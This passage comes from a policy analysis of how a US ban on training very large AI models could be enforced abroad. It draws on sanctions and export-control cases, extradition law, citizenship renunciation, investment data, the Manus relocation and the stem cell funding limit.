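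A defendant cannot plead foreign compulsion if the other country merely allows the conduct. In *United States v. Brodie* (2001), the defendants had sold water-treatment chemicals to Cuba and argued that Canadian, British and European blocking laws had compelled them. The judge rejected this because none of those laws required anyone to sell to Cuba. London Ltd would be in the same position if British law only permitted its training run. Its best defence would be an order to finish the run. A ministerial direction not to comply with the American ban would also help, but less, because prosecutors could say that London Ltd was still free to stop for commercial reasons.

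A foreign government can tell an American court what its own law requires. In *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome* (2018), a case about Chinese companies that had fixed the price of vitamin C, the Supreme Court held that judges should give such a statement respectful consideration but need not accept it as conclusive. Judges would therefore take a letter from a British minister seriously but would not be bound by it. They would be more suspicious if London Ltd had asked for the letter.

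Parent Inc. would have a weaker claim to the defence than London Ltd. Under the method used for Iran, the American parent pays the penalty, and a British order to London Ltd does not compel anyone in California. The parent could reply that Britain had taken away its control of London Ltd, much as the French court did to Fruehauf's owners. Congress should decide in advance whether losing control would excuse the parent. Such an excuse might lead parents to welcome foreign interference, so it should at least require the parent to have opposed the order and cut off all support to London Ltd.

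### London, Paris, Abu Dhabi and Beijing

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, Britain, France, the United Arab Emirates, China and the United States all acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Washington could cite that statement in defending a ban, but the other four governments' published plans also call for more AI development. Their reactions would depend heavily on whether the ban applied abroad only to Americans or also to American-owned companies.

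| | Ban on US persons only | Ban that also covers American-owned subsidiaries |
|---|---|---|
| London | Complaints, and efforts to replace the Americans | Possible direction under the 1980 Act |
| Paris | Much the same | Possible addition to the EU blocking statute, and court cases |
| Abu Dhabi | Recruitment elsewhere | Private bargaining for an exemption |
| Beijing | Recruitment of researchers who lose their jobs | Possible order forbidding compliance |

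These judgements are based on past behaviour, and a change of government could make any of them wrong. Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 aimed to make the country a producer of AI as well as a user, so ministers would dislike an order from Washington to close a London laboratory. But they would also want to protect intelligence and defence ties with the United States, and Britain could not run DeepMind for long without Google. The most plausible outcome is a negotiated delay or a licence for some of the work, unless ministers came to share the American view of the danger.

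France has more legal means of resistance, and its politicians have more often stressed technological independence. President Macron announced €109 billion of planned AI investment in February 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risks. The same threshold would trigger the pause in S. 5493, but the AI Act lets developers continue and requires them to manage the risks. A French developer with its own computers and European customers could resist in a way that Deutsche Telekom could not. An American subsidiary in Paris would probably stop and cite a commercial reason.

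The Emirati government wants to be a world leader in AI by 2031, but its plan depends on American chips. In May 2025 it promised Washington that it would align its national security rules more closely with American ones. It would have more to gain from bargaining over Stargate UAE than from passing a blocking law. If the ban also cut off the chips, the government would lose that reason for restraint and could turn to Chinese suppliers.

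Beijing might not resist a ban that applied to US persons. The ban would stop China's strongest competitors and put skilled researchers out of work, including some Chinese citizens who could go home. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls for AI to remain under human control, which leaves some room for an agreement. But it also opposes obstructing other countries' AI development, so Beijing would probably treat chip controls, or orders to companies operating in China, as hostile even if Washington had stopped US laboratories first.

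## Enforcement records against people and companies abroad

US authorities have punished many Americans and American companies for what they did abroad, but have seldom had to bring anyone home by force. The defendants in the main recent cases flew back themselves, agreed to a settlement or had a head office in the United States. An engineer who broke a US AI ban in London and stayed there would be much harder to punish.

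### An American adviser in North Korea

Virgil Griffith, an American software developer who had worked on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, spoke at a cryptocurrency conference in Pyongyang in April 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizen Who Conspired to Assist North Korea in Evading Sanctions Sentenced*, he and others explained how North Korea could use the technology to launder money and evade sanctions. Blockworks' *Virgil Griffith Sentenced to 5 Years in Prison* notes that his presentation drew on public information about open-source software. But US sanctions forbade Americans to provide any service to North Korea without a Treasury licence, which he did not have.

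Griffith was easy to catch because officials knew of his plans, as the State Department had refused him permission to make the trip, and because he later flew to Los Angeles, where the authorities arrested him at the airport in November 2019. He pleaded guilty in September 2021 to conspiring to violate IEEPA, the sanctions law. In April 2022 a judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison and fined him $100,000. He could have received 20 years, according to CoinDesk's *Former Ethereum Developer Virgil Griffith Sentenced to 5+ Years in Prison* (2022).

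Griffith's sentence shows that a court will imprison an American for sharing even public knowledge abroad. But he had helped North Korea, which almost every government treats as a threat. Singapore's police assisted the FBI, and Singapore, like other UN members, has to apply UN sanctions on North Korea. British police would have no similar duty to help investigate AI work that was lawful in Britain.

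### Americans who hacked for the Emirates

Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke served in the US military or intelligence agencies before working on Project Raven, a hacking operation for the United Arab Emirates. *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021) describes how the operation began under CyberPoint, a Baltimore contractor with a State Department licence. In late 2015 the Emirati authorities moved the work to DarkMatter, a local company. CyberPoint warned the three men that they would need a new licence to continue, but they joined DarkMatter without one.

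The men broke the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which require a licence to provide a "defence service". That includes helping foreigners design, develop or operate anything on the US Munitions List, the government's list of military and intelligence equipment. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Administrative Debarment under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), the men built and ran systems that broke into phones and computers without the owner clicking on anything. The systems gave Emirati intelligence access to tens of millions of devices. The list covers equipment specially designed for this kind of spying, so the men's work counted as a defence service even though their employer was Emirati.

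Disgruntled employees, campaigners and journalists began to expose the project in 2017, but the three men's offences continued until November 2019. In September 2021 the men admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $750,000, $600,000 and $335,000, amounts based on their earnings. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men kept to the terms.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) required Gericke and his co-defendants to leave any jobs connected with Emirati security services within 60 days and never take another. They also gave up their US security clearances for life. The agreement let them ask to be booked at the US embassy in the Emirates instead of flying home. The State Department later barred them from defence exports for at least three years. Gericke was charged over his earlier work even though he had already given up his US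 citizenship.

Van Grack and Folio, both former Justice Department lawyers, call the settlement extraordinarily lenient and suggest two reasons. First, prosecutors had to prove that the men knew they were breaking the law, and some of the same spying had reportedly gone on while CyberPoint held its licence. Second, many other Americans had done similar work without facing charges. Prosecutors enforcing an AI ban could face the second problem if they charged only three of a hundred Americans who stayed at the same London laboratory.

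The defence-services rule could also let a president restrict AI work abroad without a new statute. The Arms Export Control Act lets the president decide what belongs on the Munitions List, and courts may not review those decisions. A president could try to add the training of very large models. This would stretch a weapons law as far as using BIS's weapons rule would, and a later president could reverse the change.

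BIS appears never to have publicly penalised an individual under 15 CFR 744.6, its rule on what US persons may do for foreign employers. BIS publishes its settlements and orders, so a completed case would normally be easy to find. Americans may have obeyed the rule, BIS may have issued only private warnings, or violations may have gone unnoticed. No court has had to decide how much an employee must know about her employer's project to violate the rule.

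### Companies with affiliates abroad

Three recent cases involved American companies whose foreign affiliates did the forbidden business.

| Company | Affiliate | Value of the business | Amount paid | Amount paid as a multiple of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Chinese subsidiary | $45.3 million | More than $140 million | About 3.1 |
| Applied Materials | South Korean subsidiary | About $126 million | About $252 million | 2.0 |
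| Amidi | Chinese investment fund | $92,478 | $200,000 | About 2.2 |

Cadence, a Californian company, makes chip-design software and hardware. Its Chinese subsidiary supplied a military university that had been on BIS's Entity List since February 2015. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes how staff used an alias for the customer. The head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters. Cadence's export control officer had emailed staff about the listing the day it happened, but the exports continued until 2020.

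Cadence did not report the violations voluntarily. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty and to pay a separate civil penalty. BIS (2025) put that penalty at $95 million before BIS and the Justice Department credited part of each other's fines. The company's headquarters in San Jose made it easy to prosecute. The announcement did not mention charges against any of the employees in China.

Applied Materials, another California company, makes machines for chip factories. After the United States added SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, to the Entity List, Applied sent partly built machines to its Korean subsidiary, which finished them and shipped them to SMIC. According to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026), the company thought assembly in Korea could make the machines foreign products. BIS answered that production had begun in the United States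 and that the Korean work added few foreign parts.

Applied and its Korean subsidiary settled in February 2026 for the legal maximum, twice the value of the shipments. BIS also imposed a three-year export ban but suspended it as long as the company complied with the terms. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without action. According to BIS (2026), the executives responsible for the shipments had left the company.

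Applied's penalty was less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue. The suspended export ban was probably the greater threat, because Applied sells most of its machines abroad. Both cases depended on American goods. If London Ltd wrote its own code and trained a model on servers in Norway, the only American goods involved might be the chips. A ban would therefore need a rule that made Parent Inc. liable for London Ltd's work, as in the Iran settlements.

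BIS has also penalised companies based outside the United States. It fined Exyte, a German engineering group, $1.5 million after its Shanghai affiliate transferred controlled items to an SMIC factory within China, according to JD Supra's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte for Unlicensed In-Country Transfers*. A foreign company that needs American parts has a good reason to settle even if BIS could not force it to pay.

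Amidi, the company with the unreported Chinese investment, is the only one known to have paid a penalty under the outbound rule. Treasury discovered its April 2025 investment in the Shanghai robotics and AI company Noematrix through its own market monitoring, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000*. Treasury imposed the penalty in July 2026 but announced it only in October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty*. The case shows that Treasury can detect a very small investment, at least when the buyer is the affiliate of a well-known Silicon Valley investor. But it concerned a missing report, so it gives little idea of how Treasury would treat someone who deliberately hid a forbidden deal.

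### American laws against the foreign slave trade

Congress first tried to keep Americans out of a foreign industry in the 1790s. An act of 1794 forbade citizens and residents to equip ships in American ports to carry slaves to or between foreign countries. An act of 1800 forbade them to own any share in a ship that carried slaves between foreign countries, and forbade citizens to serve on slave ships, including foreign ones. The two laws covered equipment, capital and labour, which a broad AI ban would also have to cover.

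The government could seize the ship, an investor could owe twice the value of his share, and a sailor could go to prison for up to two years. But enforcement depended on local people, many of whom profited from the slave trade. In 1797 John Brown, a merchant in Providence, Rhode Island, lost his ship *Hope* because the local abolition society, which his brother had helped to found, pursued the case.

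Two years later the government seized another slave ship, the *Lucy*, and sent an official to buy it at auction in Bristol, Rhode Island, to keep its owner from buying it back. Hired men kidnapped the official on the day of the sale, and the owner got the ship back cheaply. In 1804 President Jefferson made a slave trader the customs collector at Bristol.

In 1820 Congress made slave trading by Americans a form of piracy, punishable by death, but for four decades nobody was hanged for it. Witnesses were often far away, and juries were reluctant to convict. Owners also learned to use foreigners to avoid prosecution. An American captain might sell his ship to a Spanish buyer on the African coast and sail on, claiming to be a passenger. The United States would not let the British navy search ships flying the American flag, so foreign slavers often flew it too.

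Weak enforcement was a bigger problem than the wording of the laws. In *United States v. Morris* (1840), the Supreme Court held that a sailor could break the 1800 act even if his ship had not yet taken any slaves on board. Enforcement improved once the government wanted it to. In August 1860 an American warship caught Nathaniel Gordon of Maine off the Congo River with nearly 900 captives. His first jury could not agree, but Lincoln's prosecutors tried him again, and he was hanged in February 1862. That April the United States agreed to let British warships search American vessels in the main slaving areas. The slave trade to Cuba, the last large market, ended within a few years.

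An AI ban would have the same weakness if the officials responsible did not believe in it. Even a determined president could not send a patrol to stop an engineer in London the way the navy stopped Gordon at sea.

### Violations that nobody finds

Port records and British naval reports document many American slaving voyages that never led to a prosecution, which is how historians can tell that the slave-trade laws failed. No similar count exists of secret consulting jobs or unreported investments, so nobody can tell from the number of penalties what share of violators the authorities catch.

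The known cases are probably also atypical. Griffith had asked for permission, and several unhappy employees of Project Raven talked to journalists. An engineer who quietly advised a foreign laboratory by video call might never attract attention. Enforcement records also leave out people the law successfully deterred, such as an American who turns down a forbidden job.

This makes it hard to decide how severe a penalty should be. Suppose an engineer could earn an extra $1 million by joining a banned project, and the authorities caught one violator in ten. The fine would have to be more than $10 million to make joining a bad bet financially. If they caught one in two, it would have to be more than $2 million. The threat of prison would affect her decision only if she expected to come within reach of an American court.

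A large training run would be harder to hide than a conversation because it needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and many employees, any of whom might reveal it. Project Raven suggests that rewards and protection for whistleblowers could do more for enforcement than longer prison sentences.

### Extradition when the work is legal abroad

If the engineer never left Britain, the US government would have to ask Britain to extradite her. Their 2003 treaty allows extradition only for conduct punishable by at least a year in prison in both countries. Britain has no ban on developing advanced AI, so the request would almost certainly fail.

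Even if Britain had its own ban, the treaty might not require it to extradite the engineer. When the alleged crime took place outside the United States, the treaty requires extradition only if British law would also punish such conduct outside Britain. Otherwise the British government can choose whether to extradite. This limit would matter less in practice, because Britain could prosecute the engineer itself.

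When the other country has no matching law, prosecutors can sometimes charge a different crime. Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of Huawei, at Vancouver airport in December 2018 in a case about American sanctions on Iran. Canada did not have the same sanctions, but a judge ruled in 2020 that the case could continue because the United States accused her of lying to a bank, and fraud is a crime in Canada too. Meng went home in 2021 after a settlement with US prosecutors. An AI engineer who lied to a bank or a cloud company about a training run might face the same kind of charge, but one who worked openly would not.

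Friendly governments may also share US concerns. In October 2022 Australian police arrested Daniel Duggan, a former US Marine pilot whom American prosecutors accuse of training Chinese military pilots without a defence-services licence. He denies it. His lawyers argued that the alleged conduct was not a crime in Australia at the time, but the attorney-general approved his extradition in December 2024. Australia is much more worried about Chinese air power than Britain is about its own AI laboratories, so the British government would be less likely to cooperate against the engineer.

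The United States has no extradition treaty with China or the United Arab Emirates. A government that wants to help can still expel someone, as the Emirates did in 2020 with Ramon Abbas, a Nigerian accused of large online frauds. A government would have little reason to do this to an American building its national AI project.

US prosecutors would also have difficulty gathering evidence abroad. Many countries will search an office for foreign prosecutors only if the suspected conduct is also a crime under their own law. Chinese law forbids people in China to give evidence to foreign criminal investigators without official approval. Cadence received only partial credit for cooperating with US investigators, in part because it had not done enough to arrange interviews with employees in China.

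American cloud companies are a better source. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a US warrant can require them to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. Prosecutors could therefore get London Ltd's files from an American company's servers in Norway, but might get nothing if London Ltd used a Norwegian company.

### The agencies that would do the work

BIS had fewer than 600 employees in 2024, including only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. Its budget was about $191 million in fiscal year 2025. A bill summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give BIS $414.2 million, but it has not become law. The FBI, which would get $11.5 billion under the same bill, worked on the Griffith, Cadence and Applied Materials cases, so BIS's budget understates what the government can spend on an important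 investigation.

Treasury's outbound programme is far smaller. Cooley's *US Outbound Investment Enforcement Is Now Live* (2025) reported that three officials ran enforcement in May 2025. They had begun emailing investors to request a call about a "confidential and time-sensitive matter", then asking how each had considered the rule before the deal. The COINS Act has since authorised money for more staff.

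Export control penalties are rising while government training and outreach for companies have slowed, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Large laboratories can hire lawyers to keep up with the rules, but a junior engineer in Zurich might not know that a new ban applied to her unless officials or her employer told her.

A small agency could probably watch the few companies able to train the largest models, but it could not check on every American engineer abroad and would have to rely on tips, tax records and public job profiles. This is a reason to put most of the legal duties on laboratories and their owners, although doing so would leave Americans at wholly foreign laboratories with little supervision.

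### Pressure without an arrest

The US government can freeze the American property of foreigners on its sanctions lists even if it cannot arrest them, and banks in other countries often close their accounts too. But prosecutors would usually need a fine or a court order before taking money from the American brokerage account of a citizen such as the engineer.

Most international payments in dollars pass through American banks. A foreigner who causes one of those banks to process a forbidden payment can face a US penalty, as JD Supra's *Enforcement of U.S. Trade Sanctions and Export Controls in 2023* explains. If an AI ban also covered payments for forbidden training runs, a British laboratory that rented Norwegian servers in dollars could be liable. The laboratory could pay in kroner instead, but its bank might still refuse the payment to protect its own access to dollars.

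Revoking passports is a less reliable way to enforce a ban. The State Department can revoke the passport of a citizen wanted on a federal felony warrant, and the Supreme Court upheld a revocation on national security grounds in *Haig v. Agee* (1981). Without a passport, the engineer could find it hard to renew her British visa. But when the United States revoked Edward Snowden's passport in 2013 after he leaked intelligence files, he got no further than Moscow, where US authorities could not arrest him. Revocation could likewise leave the engineer stuck in the country where she was doing the forbidden work. If she had a second nationality, she could travel on her other passport.

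Federal contracts matter mainly to American companies. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell cloud services to the US government, so a threat to exclude them from federal contracts could make them police their foreign subsidiaries. The same threat would not work on a French laboratory with no US government customers.

Access to American technology can matter to almost any laboratory. In April 2018 BIS cut off American supplies to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had broken an earlier export settlement. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks, without American officials having to arrest anyone in China. To get the order lifted, it paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted outside monitors.

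BIS extended its controls in November 2026 with a rule that covers advanced chips and some foreign data centres that let customers use computing power remotely, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by Wiley Rein. A worldwide funding ban that included computing services would go further, because American cloud companies could not host a covered training run for anyone. A laboratory that rented its computers from Amazon would have to stop or find another supplier, even if all its engineers were British and never visited the United States.

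## Studies of where people, money and companies go

People and companies can often respond to a restriction without breaking it. An engineer can resign or give up her citizenship, an investor can invest elsewhere, and a company can move. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from US rules about China and a US limit on stem cell funding. An AI ban would be stricter than any of these measures, so it could produce a stronger or different response.

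### Americans at Chinese chip companies

In October 2022, when BIS restricted American help for advanced Chinese chip plants, the Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 US citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Companies reacted in different ways, although a claim soon spread online that every American in the industry had resigned overnight. South China Morning Post's *China chip tool firm AMEC says its business is ‘operating as normal’* cites media reports that the equipment maker Naura and the memory chip maker YMTC stood down American workers. AMEC, a Shanghai maker of chip equipment with several Americans in its leadership, said it was carrying on as usual.

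There appears to be no public count of how many of the 43 left, stayed or changed nationality. AMEC is the best-documented company. Two of its US citizens, Ni Tuqiang and Yang Wei, gave up their status as "core technical personnel", which cut that group from nine people to seven. Shen reports in *China's top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside* that both remained employees and that AMEC cited personal reasons.

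Gerald Yin, AMEC's founder, remained its chairman after changing his nationality. He was born in Beijing, worked in Silicon Valley for two decades and became a US citizen. AMEC's annual reports listed him as American for 2022 and Chinese for 2024, according to Yicai Global's *Yin Zhiyao, the founder of China Micro Semiconductor, renounced his American citizenship* (2025). He was still chairman in August 2026, when he opened the company's new headquarters (China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026)).

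The timing suggests that the BIS rule influenced Yin, but he had other reasons to regain Chinese citizenship. He had lived in China since 2004, and the US Defense Department listed AMEC, the company he had built, as a Chinese military company for most of 2024. China was also willing to take him back. An American engineer with a two-year contract in London would have much less reason to give up her citizenship.

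The chip rule covers particular tasks, so AMEC could keep its American staff by changing their duties. A ban on "any contract, service or employment" that assists a large training run would make that harder. An American at a London AI laboratory would have to move to unrelated work, resign, give up US citizenship or break the law.

### Giving up US citizenship

To renounce her citizenship, the engineer would have to appear before a US consular officer abroad, swear an oath and convince the officer that she was acting freely. If the State Department approved, her citizenship would end as of the date of the oath. She would need a second nationality first, or she would become stateless and might lose her right to work in Britain.

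The fee for renouncing US citizenship, $2,350 for most of the past decade, matters less than the exit tax. The tax applies to people who are worth at least $2 million, whose US income tax averaged more than a set amount over five years ($206,000 for those who renounced in 2025), or who cannot certify five years of tax compliance. The law taxes them as if they had sold everything they owned the day before they renounced. In 2025 the first $890,000 of gains was exempt.

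Suppose the engineer owned shares worth $10 million in her laboratory and had paid almost nothing for them. Her taxable gain would be about $9.1 million. At 23.8 per cent, the top federal rate on long-term investment gains, she would owe about $2.2 million even if she could not sell the shares. She could postpone payment only by providing security and paying interest. Yin seems to have faced a bill of this kind. Caixin Global's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) reports that AMEC announced in January 2026 that he would sell about 7 per cent of his holding to pay taxes related to his change of nationality.

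The tax therefore discourages founders and senior researchers, who are also the people lawmakers would most want to keep within a ban's reach. A recent graduate with student debt would usually owe nothing. People who have held a green card in at least eight of the past 15 years can owe the same tax when they give it up.

The US government publishes the names of people who give up citizenship. Its lists had 6,705 names in 2020, 2,426 in 2021 and 4,820 in 2024. Consulates closed during the pandemic and built up long queues, which explains some of the variation. The lists give no reasons or occupations and include some former permanent residents, so nobody can use them to count the people who left because of the chip rule.

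Several million Americans live abroad, so even 6,705 renunciations are a tiny share. But an AI laboratory needs so few people that 100 leading researchers could staff a serious competitor. If they all renounced their citizenship in one year, that year's total would hardly change.

Renouncing citizenship does not protect people from prosecution for what they did as citizens. If an engineer helped train a banned model in March and renounced her citizenship in June, prosecutors could still charge her. Daniel Gericke was no longer American when they charged him over his work for the Emirates. If the engineer trained another model in London in July, a ban on US persons would not cover that work.

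Congress could make renouncing citizenship less attractive. A 1996 law bars former citizens from entering the country if they renounced to avoid tax, though officials have hardly ever applied it. Until 2008, tax law also kept some former citizens under special rules for ten years after they gave up citizenship. An AI ban could try to bind former citizens for a similar period, but the US could no longer base its authority on their nationality, and Britain would probably object if the US punished someone who was now only British.

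### American money in Chinese AI

Researchers at CSET, a technology and security centre at Georgetown University, used the Crunchbase database to measure American investment in Chinese AI before the Treasury's outbound rule existed. They found that US investors took part in 401 of 2,299 deals between 2015 and 2021, or 17 per cent. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, 37 per cent of all the money Chinese AI companies raised. American investors provided only part of that sum, because Chinese and other investors joined the same deals. The database did not record how much each investor paid.

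Later studies use other data. Rhodium Group's *Big Strides in a Small Yard* estimates American venture capital in China. S&P Global's *US-backed funding rounds in China fall to lowest in a decade* (2024) counts the full value of every round with a US venture investor, which helps explain why its figure for 2022 is more than six times Rhodium's. Tng and George's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026) covers AI deals with any foreign investor. Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* gives the foreign share for all sectors. China Innovation Watch reports figures from the data company Dealroom for American investors alone.

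| Source | What it measures | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group | US venture capital, all sectors | $14.4 billion in 2018 | $1.27 billion in 2022 |
| S&P Global | Rounds with a US venture investor, all sectors | $8.26 billion in 2022 | $3.93 billion in 2023 |
| Wang | Share of deal value involving foreign investors, all sectors | 54.8% in 2018 | About 20% in 2023 |
| China Innovation Watch | US share of start-up funding, all sectors | Over 20% in 2017–2018 | Under 2% in early 2025 |
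| Tng and George | Share of AI deal value involving foreign investors | 9–10% at its peak in 2018–2021 | 3.7% in 2023, 7.1% in 2025 |

The sources disagree widely about the level of foreign investment. CSET found that deals involving American investors accounted for 37 per cent of the money raised, while Tng and George put the share for all foreign investors at no more than about 10 per cent. Differences in what counts as an AI company, or as a deal with foreign participation, may account for much of the gap. The downward trend is more reliable than any single number, and most of the fall came before the outbound rule took effect in January 2025. Rhodium's series had already fallen by 91 per cent before August 2023, when President Biden signed the order that led to the rule.

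Investors had other reasons to leave. Beijing began punishing its internet companies in 2021, and Washington threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. In *Statement for the Record*, Bauerle Danzman (2024) told a congressional commission that policy in both countries was probably responsible. She also warned that PitchBook, the database she used, misses deals not reported publicly.

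By a rough calculation, the general slump in Chinese AI investment accounts for about three quarters of the fall in the value of deals with foreign investors. Investment from all sources dropped from $23.3 billion in 2021 to $7.8 billion in 2023, according to Tng and George. If deals with foreign investors made up 9.5 per cent of the 2021 total, they were worth about $2.2 billion that year, and by 2023 they were worth about $0.3 billion. Had their share stayed the same, they would still have dropped to about $0.7 billion. The remaining quarter of the fall reflects foreigners pulling back faster than Chinese investors, for whatever reason.

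The order targeted technology, but US-backed investment fell only slightly more in that sector than in others once one large deal is excluded. In S&P Global's data, the value of US-backed rounds for technology, media and telecoms companies fell by about 80 per cent in 2023, compared with 34 per cent for all other companies. A single $2 billion round for the clothing company behind Shein made up most of the other companies' 2023 total. Without it, their total fell by about 74 per cent.

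The rule probably had some effect before it applied. Wang writes that many international firms split off or shrank their Chinese operations because they expected the rule. If investors reacted to an AI ban in the same way, American money could start leaving foreign laboratories while Congress was still debating, and the laboratories would have time to find other investors.

Foreign investors have since returned to some extent. Tng and George put their share at 21.6 per cent of AI deal value in the first months of 2026, though a few very large rounds can change that figure a lot. Investors from the Gulf or Singapore also count as foreign, so the rise does not show that Americans came back. Beijing may also keep Americans out, as in April 2026 it was reportedly planning to make leading AI companies get approval before taking American money (The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment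 in its top AI firms*). If it does, both governments' restrictions would contribute to any later fall in American investment.

Chinese AI companies did not run out of money. By 2024, according to Wang, state-owned investors supplied 82 per cent of new commitments to Chinese venture funds. *Coming to the Rescue*, a study of the earlier trade war, found that state venture funds gave more follow-on money to technology start-ups that the trade war had hurt. Start-ups also responded to the trade war with more patents where these funds were more active, although those places may have differed in other ways. Wang expects the outbound rule to slow Chinese AI only slightly, because a shortage of funding is not holding it back.

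A worldwide ban on American funding would be harder to offset. The OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) reports that companies based in the United States received about 75 per cent of the world's AI venture investment in 2025, or $194 billion, against $13.9 billion in China and $13.8 billion in Britain. These figures are grouped by where the companies are based, so they don't show how much of the money came from American investors. Still, few investors outside the United States could match the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May 2026, a sum reported in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

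### Manus leaves China, and China follows

Butterfly Effect, the parent company of Manus, tried to leave one country's jurisdiction for another's. It had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it released Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks online, in March 2025. That spring, the Californian venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. Treasury then asked Benchmark whether the outbound rule covered the deal, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI*. This was unclear because Manus ran largely on other companies' models. Treasury has announced no penalty.

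In mid-2025 Manus moved its core team to Singapore and laid off staff in China (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)). The law firm Morgan Lewis argues in *The Manus Decision* (2026) that the outbound rule encourages such moves. Pension funds and other institutions worry about their exposure to China, so the venture firms they back tell Chinese start-ups to close their domestic companies, relocate staff and stop serving Chinese customers. Morgan Lewis says several AI companies have done this but gives no count. Manus also had commercial reasons to move, since leading American laboratories do not offer their models in China.

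Meta bought Manus at the end of December 2025 for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry began examining the deal in January, and on 27 April the country's main economic planning agency ordered the companies to undo it. By then the original Chinese company no longer existed and the team was in Singapore. The agency claimed authority anyway, because the engineers had developed the technology in China.

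Meta complied. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June the company had separated Manus from its data and told staff to phase out the product. In July, Chinese investors were discussing a buyback at the $2 billion price. Benchmark would not take part, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *136亿！曝腾讯牵头赎回Manus* (毕, 2026). Manus announced its return to independence in August.

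On 8 October Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, said it had raised more than $500 million. The Chinese investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund joined it (AsiaOne, *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit*, 2026). It now plans to hire both in China and abroad (China Money Network, *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition*, 2026). American investors had supported Manus at an important stage, and Chinese investors have now taken over from them as its backers.

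Washington could try something similar if an American laboratory moved to London or Abu Dhabi to escape a ban. It could claim authority over any model whose developers did the original work in California, wherever the company was registered. As with any American order abroad, enforcement would depend on what ties to the United States remained. Morgan Lewis makes the same point about China, citing the founders' families and the buyer's business there.

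But China only had to reverse a sale. Manus kept operating throughout, and its annual revenue rate reportedly rose from about $100 million to at least $400 million while Meta owned it. An AI ban would have to stop the work, which a company's owners and engineers would resist much harder than a change of shareholders.

In June 2026 China published new controls on outbound investment in AI and other fields. FDD's *China Introduces New Outbound Investment Laws To Prevent U.S. Decoupling* (2026), from a hawkish Washington think tank, says the controls followed a ban on AI workers leaving the country. The United States could not easily impose a similar exit ban, because its courts protect citizens' freedom to travel abroad.

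### The US limit on stem cell funding

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could fund research on human embryonic stem cells only if the cell lines already existed. Unlike Germany's Stem Cell Act, his policy banned nothing, so American scientists could still create new lines with private or state money. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research.

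In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern measured the policy's effect by counting later papers that cited the founding work on embryonic stem cells and comparing American authors with foreign ones. To allow for general changes in American science, they made the same comparison for RNA interference, a field of genetics that took off at about the same time but that the policy did not affect.

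American stem cell research ran 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. Output then recovered, mainly through researchers at elite American universities and Americans who worked with foreign partners. The comparison cannot rule out causes specific to stem cells, such as support for the field from Britain and some other countries in those years.

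The study measured papers, so it is better evidence of where work happened than of where people lived. Some scientists did leave. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell researcher in San Francisco, moved to Cambridge, England, in 2001, having announced his departure before Bush made his decision. His move suggests that uncertainty alone can lead someone to leave, but a few famous departures don't show that many scientists left.

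A ban would close most of the routes these scientists used. An AI researcher in Boston could not turn to private money, because the work would be illegal. If the ban also covered Americans abroad, she could not join a team in Cambridge, England, either. American output would therefore probably fall further than it did for stem cells and stay down.

### Where AI researchers and computers are

How much a US ban could slow AI elsewhere depends on how much foreign laboratories rely on American staff, money and chips. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, studied researchers whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of roughly the top fifth, 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China. Among those at American institutions, 38 per cent had earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States.

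Figures from conference papers suggest a weakness in any ban based on nationality. Many researchers at American laboratories grew up abroad, and the ban would no longer cover those without citizenship or a green card once they left the United States. Conference papers are an imperfect guide, though, because the leading companies now publish much less about how they train models.

AI researchers might not leave the US quickly after a ban. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at US institutions in 2025. But those researchers had well-paid, lawful jobs, and a ban would take away the main reason to stay.

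Chinese laboratories already work largely without Americans. A 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston examined the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote papers for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. A ban that applied to US persons would have little effect on such a team.

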